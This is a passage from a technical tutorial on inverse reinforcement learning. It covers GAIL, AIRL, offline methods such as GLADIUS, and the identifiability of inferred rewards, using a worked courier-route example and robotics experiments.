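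Route probabilities also help predict where a driver is going. If a taxi is heading west, its route so far is a very inefficient way to reach destinations in the east, so those destinations become less likely under Bayes' theorem. The analyst must still supply a prior for each destination, and in one example the prior largely determined how the probability was split between two western destinations. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the same drivers' records to predict the next turn, routes and destinations.

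The features left out time of day and weather, which Ziebart and colleagues planned to add. A driver who avoids a road only at rush hour would therefore appear to dislike it slightly at all times of day. Any of the taxi drivers could probably have named such roads.

### The same equations in economics

Rust's approach to the bus engines leads to the same equations. If the unseen part of each action's reward follows the Gumbel distribution described earlier, with scale σ and an average of zero, the expected value of the best option is:

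V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), summed over the actions

With σ = 1, this is the formula in the backward pass. Rawat and Rust conclude that maximum causal entropy IRL is nearly identical to the economists' dynamic discrete choice model. Rust's own fitting method has the same structure, with an outer loop that adjusts the weights and an inner loop that solves the planning problem.

In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid most of that planning. They estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data and used them to calculate the long-run total of each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, this requires solving K + 1 sets of linear equations once, instead of solving a new planning problem after every change in the weights. The results are noisier because the estimated choice probabilities contain errors.

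The two fields interpret the randomness differently. In the economists' model, the entropy term is the average benefit from factors the analyst can't see. The IRL version assumes that a person values variety for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person would.

When someone chooses an action, the hidden part of its reward averages −σ ln π(a | s), so it is larger for rarer choices. For the courier, it was worth an average of about 5.1 minutes of driving on trips by C and 1.1 minutes on trips by B. Perhaps C was unusually clear on those two days, or the courier had an errand on the way.

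Gleave and Toyer offer a third interpretation, in which the randomness represents mistakes. All three fit the log equally well, but they can lead to different conclusions about whether a change would help the courier. Suppose the town closes route C. If the courier had good hidden reasons for using it, the closure is as bad for them as adding about 0.24 minutes to each trip. If the trips by C were mistakes, the closure saves them about 0.35 minutes per trip, because it removes their worst option. We can't tell from the log which is right, but the courier may remember why they took route C.

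## Fitting neural network rewards without a model of the dynamics

Most of the fitting methods described so far use known dynamics to solve a planning problem after every change to the reward. That is practical on a road map but much harder for a robot arm. In one experiment described below, the arm's state consisted of 32 numbers for its joint angles, positions and speeds. Dividing the range of each into just ten intervals would give 10³² states. Rawat and Rust point out that the size of such a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. There is also no table of what happens when a gripper pushes a plate against a dish rack.

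### Learning the reward and the controller together

Maximum entropy IRL needs Z, the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories, where R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from trial runs instead:

Z ≈ average of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ), over the sampled trajectories

Here q(τ) is the probability that the robot's controller produces trajectory τ. Dividing by q, called importance weighting, corrects for the controller producing some trajectories more often than others.

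The courier's routes show why the choice of controller matters. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the route probabilities unchanged, so we can set exp(R) to 6 for route A, 12 for B and 2 for C, which makes Z equal to 20. Suppose the trial runs use C 98 per cent of the time and A and B 1 per cent each. Nearly every run then contributes 2/0.98, or about 2, to the estimate of Z, while the rare runs on A and B contribute 600 and 1,200. The average approaches 20 over many runs, but a small sample will usually give about 2. If the trial runs use each route as often as the courier does, every run contributes exactly 20.

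The best controller for estimating Z is therefore one that already behaves well under the current reward. Finn and colleagues improve the two together:

1. Run the controller a few times and add the new trajectories to those from earlier rounds.
2. Adjust the reward network to increase the average reward of the demonstrations minus ln Z.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new reward, then return to step 1.

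For the third step, the program fits a linear model of the dynamics around the latest trajectories. The method therefore does use a model, but it learns the model from its own trials and uses it only near those trajectories. A limit on how much the controller can change in one round keeps the controller within that area and stops it from adapting too closely to a poor early reward.

The researchers tested this on a PR2, a research robot. They moved its arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. The first task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. With a cost function the researchers had written by hand, the robot moved fast but roughly and cracked a plate. The second task was to pour 15 almonds into a cup that the robot had to find by camera. The table gives the success rate for the plate and the share of almonds that landed in the cup.

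| Task and type of reward | Earlier method with fixed sampling | Controller trained along with the reward | New controller trained on the finished reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simpler reward without a network | 0% | 0% | – |

Learning the plate task took 90 trial runs of five seconds each, so the arm moved for less than eight minutes.

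The 34 per cent figure is a serious weakness if the aim is a reward that works in new situations. Finn and colleagues found that for complex tasks, the reward tended to explain the demonstrations only locally. They note that one can still keep the controller and discard the reward, but this is a form of imitation.

### What the researchers added by hand

The network replaced hand-designed features, but it had thousands of adjustable weights to learn from only a few dozen demonstrations. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to constrain it. One penalizes abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The other penalizes increases in the cost during a demonstration, on the assumption that a person trying to reach a goal gets steadily closer to it.

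That assumption is domain knowledge. It suits placing a plate in a rack, but it would make little sense for stirring a pot. In simulated tests, the smoothness penalty improved performance in all four settings and the progress penalty in three. Without the smoothness penalty, the simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole.

The researchers also chose the network's inputs. For the plate task, these were the position and velocity of the gripper relative to the target, without the joint angles. They tried learning a cost function directly from camera images, but found the problem too underdetermined for this to work.

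### A game between two networks

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to infer a reward when the goal is only to copy the expert. They proved that if the reward can be any function of state and action, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy that visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the expert does. This amounts to matching feature expectations with a separate feature for every state-action pair.

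An exact match isn't useful in practice, because the learner would have to avoid everything that a limited set of demonstrations happened to leave out. The method in the paper is GAIL, which an earlier section compared with GRACE, and it allows an approximate match. Its network, called a discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair of state and action came from the expert. The discriminator's weights change to increase the following quantity, and the learner's policy changes to reduce it:

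E[ln D(s, a)] for the expert + E[ln(1 − D(s, a))] for the learner − λH(π)

The last term rewards the learner for varying its actions, though Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks. In each round, the learner acts in the environment, and the program updates the discriminator on the new data, then adjusts the learner slightly to increase its total of −ln(1 − D).

Suppose a learner starts by choosing the courier's three routes at random. The best possible discriminator then gives these values:

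| Route | Courier's trips | Learner's trips | D | Learner's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| B | 60% | 33% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| C | 10% | 33% | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The learner moves towards B because the courier uses it more than the learner does. The discriminator measures the difference between their route frequencies, so once these match, D is 0.5 for every route and every route earns the same reward of 0.69. Rewards from this final discriminator would not teach a new learner to prefer any route.

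GAIL imitated experts very well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 steps. On a simulated humanoid robot, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on only one task, in which an arm reached for a target.

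GAIL's main drawback is the amount of trial and error it requires. It needed about as many trial steps as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward. That much trial and error is acceptable in a simulator, but not with hospital patients.

### Recovering a reward from the game

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward remains when the game ends. Their method, AIRL, builds the learner's own choice probabilities into the formula:

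D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The program trains only f. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5, but this now requires f to equal ln π(a | s). For the courier, f becomes ln 0.3 for A, ln 0.6 for B and ln 0.1 for C. These values differ from one another by the same amounts as the tabular rewards did earlier.

For a sequence of choices, f equals Q(s, a) − V(s), which combines the reward with whatever the dynamics make possible afterwards. Take the slow lane that leads to an empty motorway. Its f is high because of the motorway, and would stay high if the motorway closed. Fu and colleagues therefore split f in two:

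f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward, and h is a "potential" that captures the long-run value of each state. Terms of this form do not change which policy is best, as a later section explains. In the example, g would be low for the slow lane and h would be high for the motorway. If the motorway closed, an analyst could keep g, discard h and plan again.

The training loop has four steps:

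1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Train g and h so that D separates the expert's transitions from the learner's.
3. Set the learner's reward to ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f − ln π.
4. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning method, and return to step 1.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and that h equals the true value function plus a constant. They assume that the true reward depends only on the state, each action has a deterministic outcome, the expert follows the maximum causal entropy policy, and training reaches its optimum.

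The states must also be linked. Two states are linked if an agent could reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. A game in which a piece must alternate between black and white squares on every move breaks this condition. A bonus on all the white squares would add the same amount to every policy's total, so behaviour could never reveal it. Allowing the piece to stay where it is would link the two colours.

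Someone who knows the task has to judge whether the reward depends only on the state. A taxi driver who dislikes left turns has a preference about actions, which g(s) cannot represent unless the state records the last turn.

### The ant with two disabled legs

In small random problems with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. A version whose reward also depended on actions recovered something close to f. When the researchers changed the dynamics, the policy trained on this second reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

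The ant experiment from the first section was a larger test of the same idea. The researchers shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs, then trained a new policy to move using each inferred reward. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from a discriminator that judges whole trajectories | −43.4 |
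| GAIL's policy, copied from the intact ant | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, although the intact ant had run sideways. None of the other inferred rewards or policies moved it forwards. The ant trained on AIRL's reward still scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

The state-only restriction can also make imitation worse when the dynamics stay the same. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with a reward that could also depend on actions. The expert scored 1,811.2. An analyst who wants a reward that carries over to new dynamics may have to accept a poorer match to the demonstrations.

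### Learning from stored records

All three methods above let a partly trained learner act, which rules out many uses in medicine and business. Offline methods use only stored transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They usually learn Q first and calculate the reward from it.

Recorded choices determine only the differences between the Q-values in a state. Adding 5 to every Q-value in one state leaves the softmax probabilities there unchanged. But it raises the value of arriving in that state, which changes the calculated reward of every action that leads there.

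*IQ-Learn* (2021) adapts GAIL's matching of visits so that the program learns Q directly. Its objective, as a function of Q, has no local maxima below the global maximum, so a program can maximize it by gradient ascent without training a discriminator. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* points out that the resulting Q may not satisfy the Bellman equation, in which Q equals the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. If it doesn't, subtracting the discounted future value from Q does not give a valid reward.

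The same paper introduces GLADIUS, which enforces the Bellman equation with the help of an "anchor action". In every state, the analyst must already know the reward of one action. GLADIUS looks for the Q-function that minimises the sum of two averages over the records:

average of −ln π(a | s), over all records

average of (r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s, a))², counting only the anchor actions

The first term is the behavioural cloning loss, and it determines the differences between Q-values. The second term determines their level, because r is known for the anchor actions.

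E[V(s′)], the average value of the next state, is hard to estimate because a stored transition records only one next state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. The average is 5, but each record differs from it by 5, so the squared error is large even when Q is exactly right. Minimising that error would favour Q-functions that give the two states more similar values.

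GLADIUS corrects for this with a second network, ζ(s, a), that predicts V(s′). The program alternates between two updates:

1. Adjust ζ to predict the value of the recorded next states more accurately.
2. Adjust Q to reduce the objective, using the squared error for each recorded next state minus γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))².

The subtraction removes the error that comes from chance. GLADIUS then computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a), without estimating the transition probabilities. In simulations of Rust's bus problem, including one with a very large number of states, it did at least as well as existing methods.

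The method infers rewards only for states that the demonstrator reaches. It also postpones some modelling of the dynamics. The stored transitions are enough to forecast the effect of a new payment or penalty, but a forecast for changed dynamics still needs a model of those dynamics.

### Choosing an anchor

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists the data and the known anchor rewards among the inputs to GLADIUS. No algorithm can check these rewards against the choices in the data, because any values fit the choices equally well. For this reason, Rawat and Rust call the assumption that the rewards are known "far from innocuous."

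Knowledge of the domain sometimes suggests a good anchor. In a study that Rawat and Rust summarise, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used the text of chapters to model readers of serial fiction, and simulated different paywalls. They used the option to leave as the anchor and set its reward to zero. This is reasonable if a reader who leaves gets nothing more from the story. Someone who runs the platform would know whether readers tend to come back.

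A small invented example shows what depends on the anchor. Suppose a story has two chapters left. At the first of them, 80 per cent of readers continue and 20 per cent leave for good. Half of those who continue also read the last chapter. If leaving is worth zero and there is no discounting:

reward of the last chapter = ln(50/50) = 0

value of reaching the last chapter = ln(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.693

reward of the chapter before it = ln(80/20) − 0.693 = 0.693

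Now suppose leaving just before the ending is actually worth −1, because readers hate not knowing what happens. The same records then imply rewards of −1 for the last chapter and 1.693 for the one before it.

| Planned change | Forecast if leaving is always worth 0 | Forecast if leaving before the ending is worth −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% read the next-to-last chapter | 80% |
| Remove the last chapter | 67% | 84% |
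| Charge for the last chapter, reducing its reward by 1 | 73% | 73% |

The two anchors give opposite predictions about whether removing the last chapter would gain or lose readers, but the same prediction about the paywall. The charge changes a reward by a known amount and doesn't alter the structure of the story. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some forecasts don't depend on the choice of anchor, even when the data cannot identify the reward. The zero anchor may therefore be fairly safe for predicting the effect of a paywall, provided the analyst can convert the price into units of reward.

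### Inferred rewards in robotics and driving

Many robots and cars that use an inferred reward also have a planner. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe inferring a reward by IRL and then planning with it as the dominant way to plan from demonstrations in complex continuous control, including off-road navigation and autonomous driving. The planner repeatedly simulates a few seconds ahead and picks the best plan under the learned reward. Engineers often prefer this to a learned policy because they can add safety limits and inspect the plans. Planning requires a model of the dynamics, though a rough one can be enough.

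Han and colleagues combined such a planner with a discriminator and tested it on a simulated vehicle, using four demonstrations that all began within a metre of the same point. They then started the vehicle at random places in a 40-metre square. The planner succeeded from significantly more of these unfamiliar places than a GAIL policy did, although it planned at most 3 metres ahead and its model left out slipping and suspension. They excluded AIRL from this comparison because it had not learned the original task properly.

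In theory, their discriminator should also give a constant output once the learner matches the demonstrator. It was still useful in unfamiliar places, perhaps because training ended without a perfect match. The planner also used a separate network that estimated long-run value, which may explain part of the result.

Handwritten rewards remain the simpler choice where engineers can state the goal. Both Ho and Ermon and Fu and colleagues trained their simulated experts on handwritten rewards, which let them score the results but also means that IRL wasn't needed to make those robots walk. The case for inferring a reward is stronger for tasks like placing the plate, where the handwritten reward caused damage.

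Large end-to-end models are the other main alternative. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift in robotics towards systems that blur or replace the boundaries between perception, planning and control. Vision-language-action models, for example, take in images and instructions and produce actions. Such a model can learn to imitate demonstrations without inferring a reward, but it then shares behavioural cloning's weakness in unfamiliar situations. Gammelli and colleagues note that engineers often combine learned and hand-designed parts. For example, a robot may use a large network to recognise a dish rack and a planner with an explicit reward to put the plate in it.

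## Finding what the data leave open and testing the result

Even if an analyst had unlimited records, the correct dynamics and discount factor, and the right behavioural model, many different rewards would explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well. A reward is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from changes that don't affect its intended use, so identifiability depends partly on that use.

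### Counting the unknowns

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a counting argument. With n states and k actions in each, a tabular reward has n × k unknown numbers. The demonstrator's policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. In Rust's bus problem, a tabular reward would have 180 unknowns and Zurcher's policy would supply only 90 independent probabilities, so no number of maintenance records could determine the other 90.

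Cao and colleagues also show what the missing numbers are. They assume causal entropy maximisation, where α sets how much the demonstrator values variety. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

The demonstrations determine the first term but don't constrain v, so behaviour alone can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the situations it leads to. The courier's original log didn't have this problem because each trip was a single choice with nothing after it.

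The simplest option is to set v to zero everywhere, which gives r = α ln π(a | s). Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It fits any behaviour perfectly, since it gives higher rewards to the actions the demonstrator takes more often in each state.

### Why the added terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, came to the same freedom from the opposite direction. They asked which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer is potential-based shaping. Give each state a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

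r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra terms add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential in the middle of the path appears twice with opposite signs. For example, the γΦ(s₁) in one bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next. If the path has T steps, what remains is:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The demonstrator can't change where they started, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever and γ is below 1. If the task ends, the term is zero as long as every final state has a potential of zero. Each Q(s, a) therefore falls by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action and the softmax probabilities don't change.

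The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward and adding a constant, no other kind of change preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics. More changes preserve them if the dynamics are known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set for a given task. For instance, a perfectly consistent courier would behave the same way if a route they never use became even worse.

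### A parcel locker at the junction

Suppose the courier drives from the depot to a junction and then to a customer, with γ = 1. The potential is 5 at the junction and 0 at the depot and the customer.

| Leg | True reward | Added terms | Inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depot to junction | −10 | 5 − 0 | −5 |
| Junction to customer | −4 | 0 − 5 | −9 |
| Whole trip | −14 | 0 | −14 |

As long as every trip ends at a customer, the two rewards give the same total and predict the same behaviour.

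Now a parcel locker opens at the junction, so the trip can end there. The courier must choose between this delivery and a rival one that doesn't pass the junction and is worth −7 under both rewards. Under the true reward, the trip to the locker is worth −10, so the courier takes the rival 95 per cent of the time under the softmax rule. Under the inferred reward, the trip to the locker is worth −5, so the courier is forecast to choose it 88 per cent of the time. The bonus of 5 for reaching the junction no longer cancels, because the courier never drives the leg on which it would have been subtracted.

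Ng, Harada and Russell's result on shaping covers all possible dynamics, but it requires final states to have zero potential and applies to bonuses that depend on the transition that actually occurs. An IRL program often stores one number for each state and action, which already includes an average over next states under the old dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that two such rewards can be equivalent under those dynamics yet predict different behaviour under new ones.

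Similarly, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best if the task never ends or always takes the same number of steps. Otherwise, a positive constant rewards the demonstrator for taking longer.

### What makes the reward unique

The data leave one number per state undetermined, so an analyst needs that many numbers from another source. An anchor action, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state, supplies exactly enough, provided those known rewards are correct and the analyst also knows the dynamics and the discount factor. If the dispatcher knows that the leg from the junction to the customer costs 4, the potential at the junction must be zero.

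A second approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. All the actions in a state then have the same immediate reward, so the demonstrator can prefer action a to action b only because of where it leads:

α[ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] v(s′)

With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknowns, and most policies have no state-only reward that explains them. An analyst can therefore test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If no v comes close to satisfying the equations, the demonstrator probably cares about the actions themselves, or some other part of the model is wrong.

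Cao and colleagues prove that, if a solution exists, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked in the sense that Fu and colleagues used for AIRL. This result requires either that the outcome of every action is certain or that each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. They added the requirement about actions because the earlier theorem did not state the role of actions precisely. For example, in a world with only one action, every state can be linked to every other, but an observer learns nothing from watching someone take it.

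The third approach is to observe the same reward at work in two environments. Each environment has its own policy, dynamics and discount factor, and the two formulas for the reward must agree for every state and action:

α ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = α ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

This gives n × k equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant if the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that, in terms of shaping, the environments differ enough when only trivial potentials change the reward in the same way in both.

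The locker creates a second environment of this kind. If the courier chooses the rival delivery over the trip to the junction by 20 to 1 once the locker is open, the trip must be worth ln 20, or about 3, less than the rival. The rival is worth −7, so the trip is worth about −10, which is its true value. This assumes that the locker's opening did not change what the courier wants.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a check that a computer can run. For each action, the program places I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank (number of independent columns) 2n − 1. Two demonstrators with the same dynamics but different discount factors can be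 enough. The dynamics must then meet the same condition as for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. A courier near the end of a shift gets the same reward for each action as in the morning but has less future to plan for. Cao and colleagues prove that choices at different times can then identify the reward up to a constant. Their result requires that the reward not change over time, that the analyst know the value of each possible final state, and that the available actions produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits. It must also be possible to reach every state in the same number of steps. The analyst needs data from many complete shifts because each includes only one final hour.

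### What stays open

Some parts of a reward cannot be identified, however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, meaning one that the demonstrator's actions don't affect, such as the weather. A courier might love or hate rain, but it falls on every route, so the courier's choice of route doesn't reveal which. This gap doesn't affect forecasts of the courier's routes, but it would matter to someone deciding how much to pay couriers for working on wet days.

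A short list of features can remove much of the ambiguity. If the courier's reward can depend only on minutes and school streets, the analyst can't add a bonus for reaching the junction unless some combination of those two features is equivalent to it. Rolland and colleagues give a version of the rank check for rewards of this form, which is easier to pass with fewer features. This is another reason to ask a domain specialist for a short list, though the list helps only if it contains what the demonstrator cares about.

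With real data, a pair of environments can pass the rank check and still be almost useless. Suppose the locker is nearly always full, so only one trip in a hundred can end there, and the courier learns whether it is full only on arrival. The potential of 5 at the junction then changes the value of setting out by only 0.05. Estimating the potential from that value multiplies any error in the value by a hundred.

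For this reason, the rank check cannot guarantee transfer when the analyst has demonstrations instead of the exact policies, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2024. They instead measured the angles between the two environments' sets of undetectable reward changes. Their guarantee covers any new dynamics if the two environments are different enough, but only small changes in the dynamics if the demonstrations come from a single environment.

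### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

Some environments are much more informative than others, which matters when an analyst can choose them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that picks dynamics from a fixed list and asks an expert for a demonstration under each choice. This approach suits a robotics laboratory where changing an object's friction or weight is easy but a skilled operator's time is limited.

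The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For any change in the weights, the program can calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond under given dynamics. A strong response means that a few demonstrations would reveal a lot about that change. Shaping terms produce no response at all. The program scores each environment by its information gain:

gain = largest value, over all changes in the weights, of (information in this environment) / (information already gathered)

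If the courier's records contain plenty of evidence about minutes and very little about tolls, a district with a toll road will score highly.

The method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest gain. Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. Environments not on the list have an extra error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal.

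They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a list of 10 environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss of true reward over 1,000 environments the learner had not seen. The table gives this loss, multiplied by 100, for lists whose environments all differed from one another about equally and for lists whose environments differed unevenly.

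| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chosen by information gain, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method of choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The bottom two rows don't fit the usual argument for IRL well. With demonstrations from only one environment, copying the expert's actions transferred better than inferring a reward. Variety among the environments mattered more than how they were chosen, at least when the environments on the list were equally different.

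Choosing carefully saved more effort in a set of 100 random mazes with three goals. The version without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked all the goals but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the other squares were worth the same.

The experts in these tests were simulated, and they behaved as the model assumes in every new environment from the first step. A courier sent to an unfamiliar district would spend some weeks learning the streets, and the early trips could mislead the program. The program was also given the expert's level of consistency. The version without a warm-up did best in these comparisons, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

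### Keeping every reward that fits

An analyst with only one environment can keep every reward that fits the data and check whether they all lead to the same decision. Suppose the analyst knows only that the whole trip costs 14 and that neither leg has a negative cost. The leg from the depot to the junction could then cost anything from 0 to 14. The rival delivery costs 7, so the locker is the better choice under some of these rewards and the rival under others, and the average cost of 7 gives a tie. If the dispatcher adds that the leg to the junction is the more expensive of the two, it must cost more than 7. The rival is then the better choice under every remaining reward, although nobody knows the leg's exact cost.

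Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator who is close enough to optimal and does things none of the others did rules out further rewards. But a reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set, and a program may return it unless the analyst adds a rule against it.

When the rewards that fit the demonstrations favour different policies, someone has to decide which policy to use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three options. A program can use any reward that fits, as many IRL methods do, though it may not be the right one. It can choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest, which may be too cautious and is hard to compute. Or it can minimise the average loss over all the rewards that fit,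 which is the same as planning with the average reward.

The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. A uniform prior that lets every reward vary between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour some policies, because more of the rewards in that range make them optimal. They instead limit the values and advantages that a reward implies, in a way that gives every policy equal weight. After rescaling, the average reward then has a simple formula:

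| Behavioural model | Average reward in the states the demonstrator visited |
| --- | --- |
| Exact optimality | 1 for the demonstrator's action, 0 for any other |
| Causal entropy maximisation | ln π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann rationality | ln π(a \| s) − ln of the highest action probability in that state |

An analyst can calculate these from the records without solving a planning problem. In the original environment, the best policy for the average reward is also best for the true reward.

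In a new environment, the result is close to imitation. The formula for causal entropy maximisation is again the trivial estimator, and the one for exact optimality is among the rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann used to show that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences. Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid in which the new environment reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. Under the resulting policy, the agent tried to replay the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. Lazzati and Metelli assumed no knowledge of the domain, and it is hard to see what would work better under that assumption. The result suggests that when an inferred reward does transfer well, much of that success comes from the features, anchors and extra environments that people supplied.

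### A testing procedure

No single test covers all the ways an inferred reward can be wrong. The four below are in rough order of effort.

| Test | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict held-out demonstrations | Missing features, a poor choice rule, overfitting | Any error that leaves behaviour unchanged |
| Measure the distance between rewards | Fits that disagree about which policies are better | Errors that all the fits share |
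| Plan or forecast in a changed environment | Rewards that depend on the old dynamics | Problems with changes that nobody tried |
| Ask specialists about the implied trade-offs | Wrong signs and implausible prices | Errors that look reasonable |

For the first test, the analyst sets some demonstrations aside, fits the reward to the rest and checks how well it predicts the ones set aside. This would reveal the flaw in the courier model that used only minutes, which predicts too many trips by route A. It can't detect shaping, because every shaped version of a reward makes the same predictions.

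Cao and colleagues demonstrate this failure on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a program the exact dynamics and the exact policy for γ = 0.95, which is more information than any held-out set could provide. From six random starting points, the program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, with errors in the action probabilities of around one in ten thousand, but the rewards were wrong. When the program also received the policy for γ = 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

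Comparing two rewards number by number, by contrast, counts harmless differences as errors. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC in 2020 to avoid this, and Skalse and colleagues followed in 2023 with a family of distances called STARC. Both approaches remove shaping from each reward, rescale the results to a common size and measure how far apart they are. Unlike EPIC, STARC uses the dynamics, and its distances place upper and lower limits on how much true reward an agent could lose in the worst case by optimising the wrong reward. The distance that Skalse and Abate used to study misspecification belongs to the STARC family.

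For a single choice, the calculation can be as simple as:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards across the options. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent, and 1 means they are exact opposites. Across the courier's original three routes, the distance between the full model and the one that uses only minutes is 0.44. Adding the 9-minute road past three school streets raises it to 0.63, so the distance depends on which options the analyst includes.

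Outside simulations, nobody knows the true reward, but an analyst can still fit the reward several times, with different halves of the data or different starting points, and measure the distances between the results. Large distances show that the data do not determine the reward. Small distances are less reassuring, because these measures are designed to ignore shaping. In the courier's two-leg trip, the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0 before the locker opens, but it is 1 if an analyst recalculates it for the choice between the locker and the rival.

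Changing the environment directly tests whether an inferred reward transfers. In a simulator, the analyst alters the dynamics, trains a new agent on the inferred reward and scores it with the true one. An agent trained on the true reward should be scored in the same altered environment, as in the experiment with the disabled ant, because otherwise a poor score might come from the training rather than the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues' results show why one altered environment is not enough. A reward learned in a single environment did badly when judged by its worst result across 1,000 environments.

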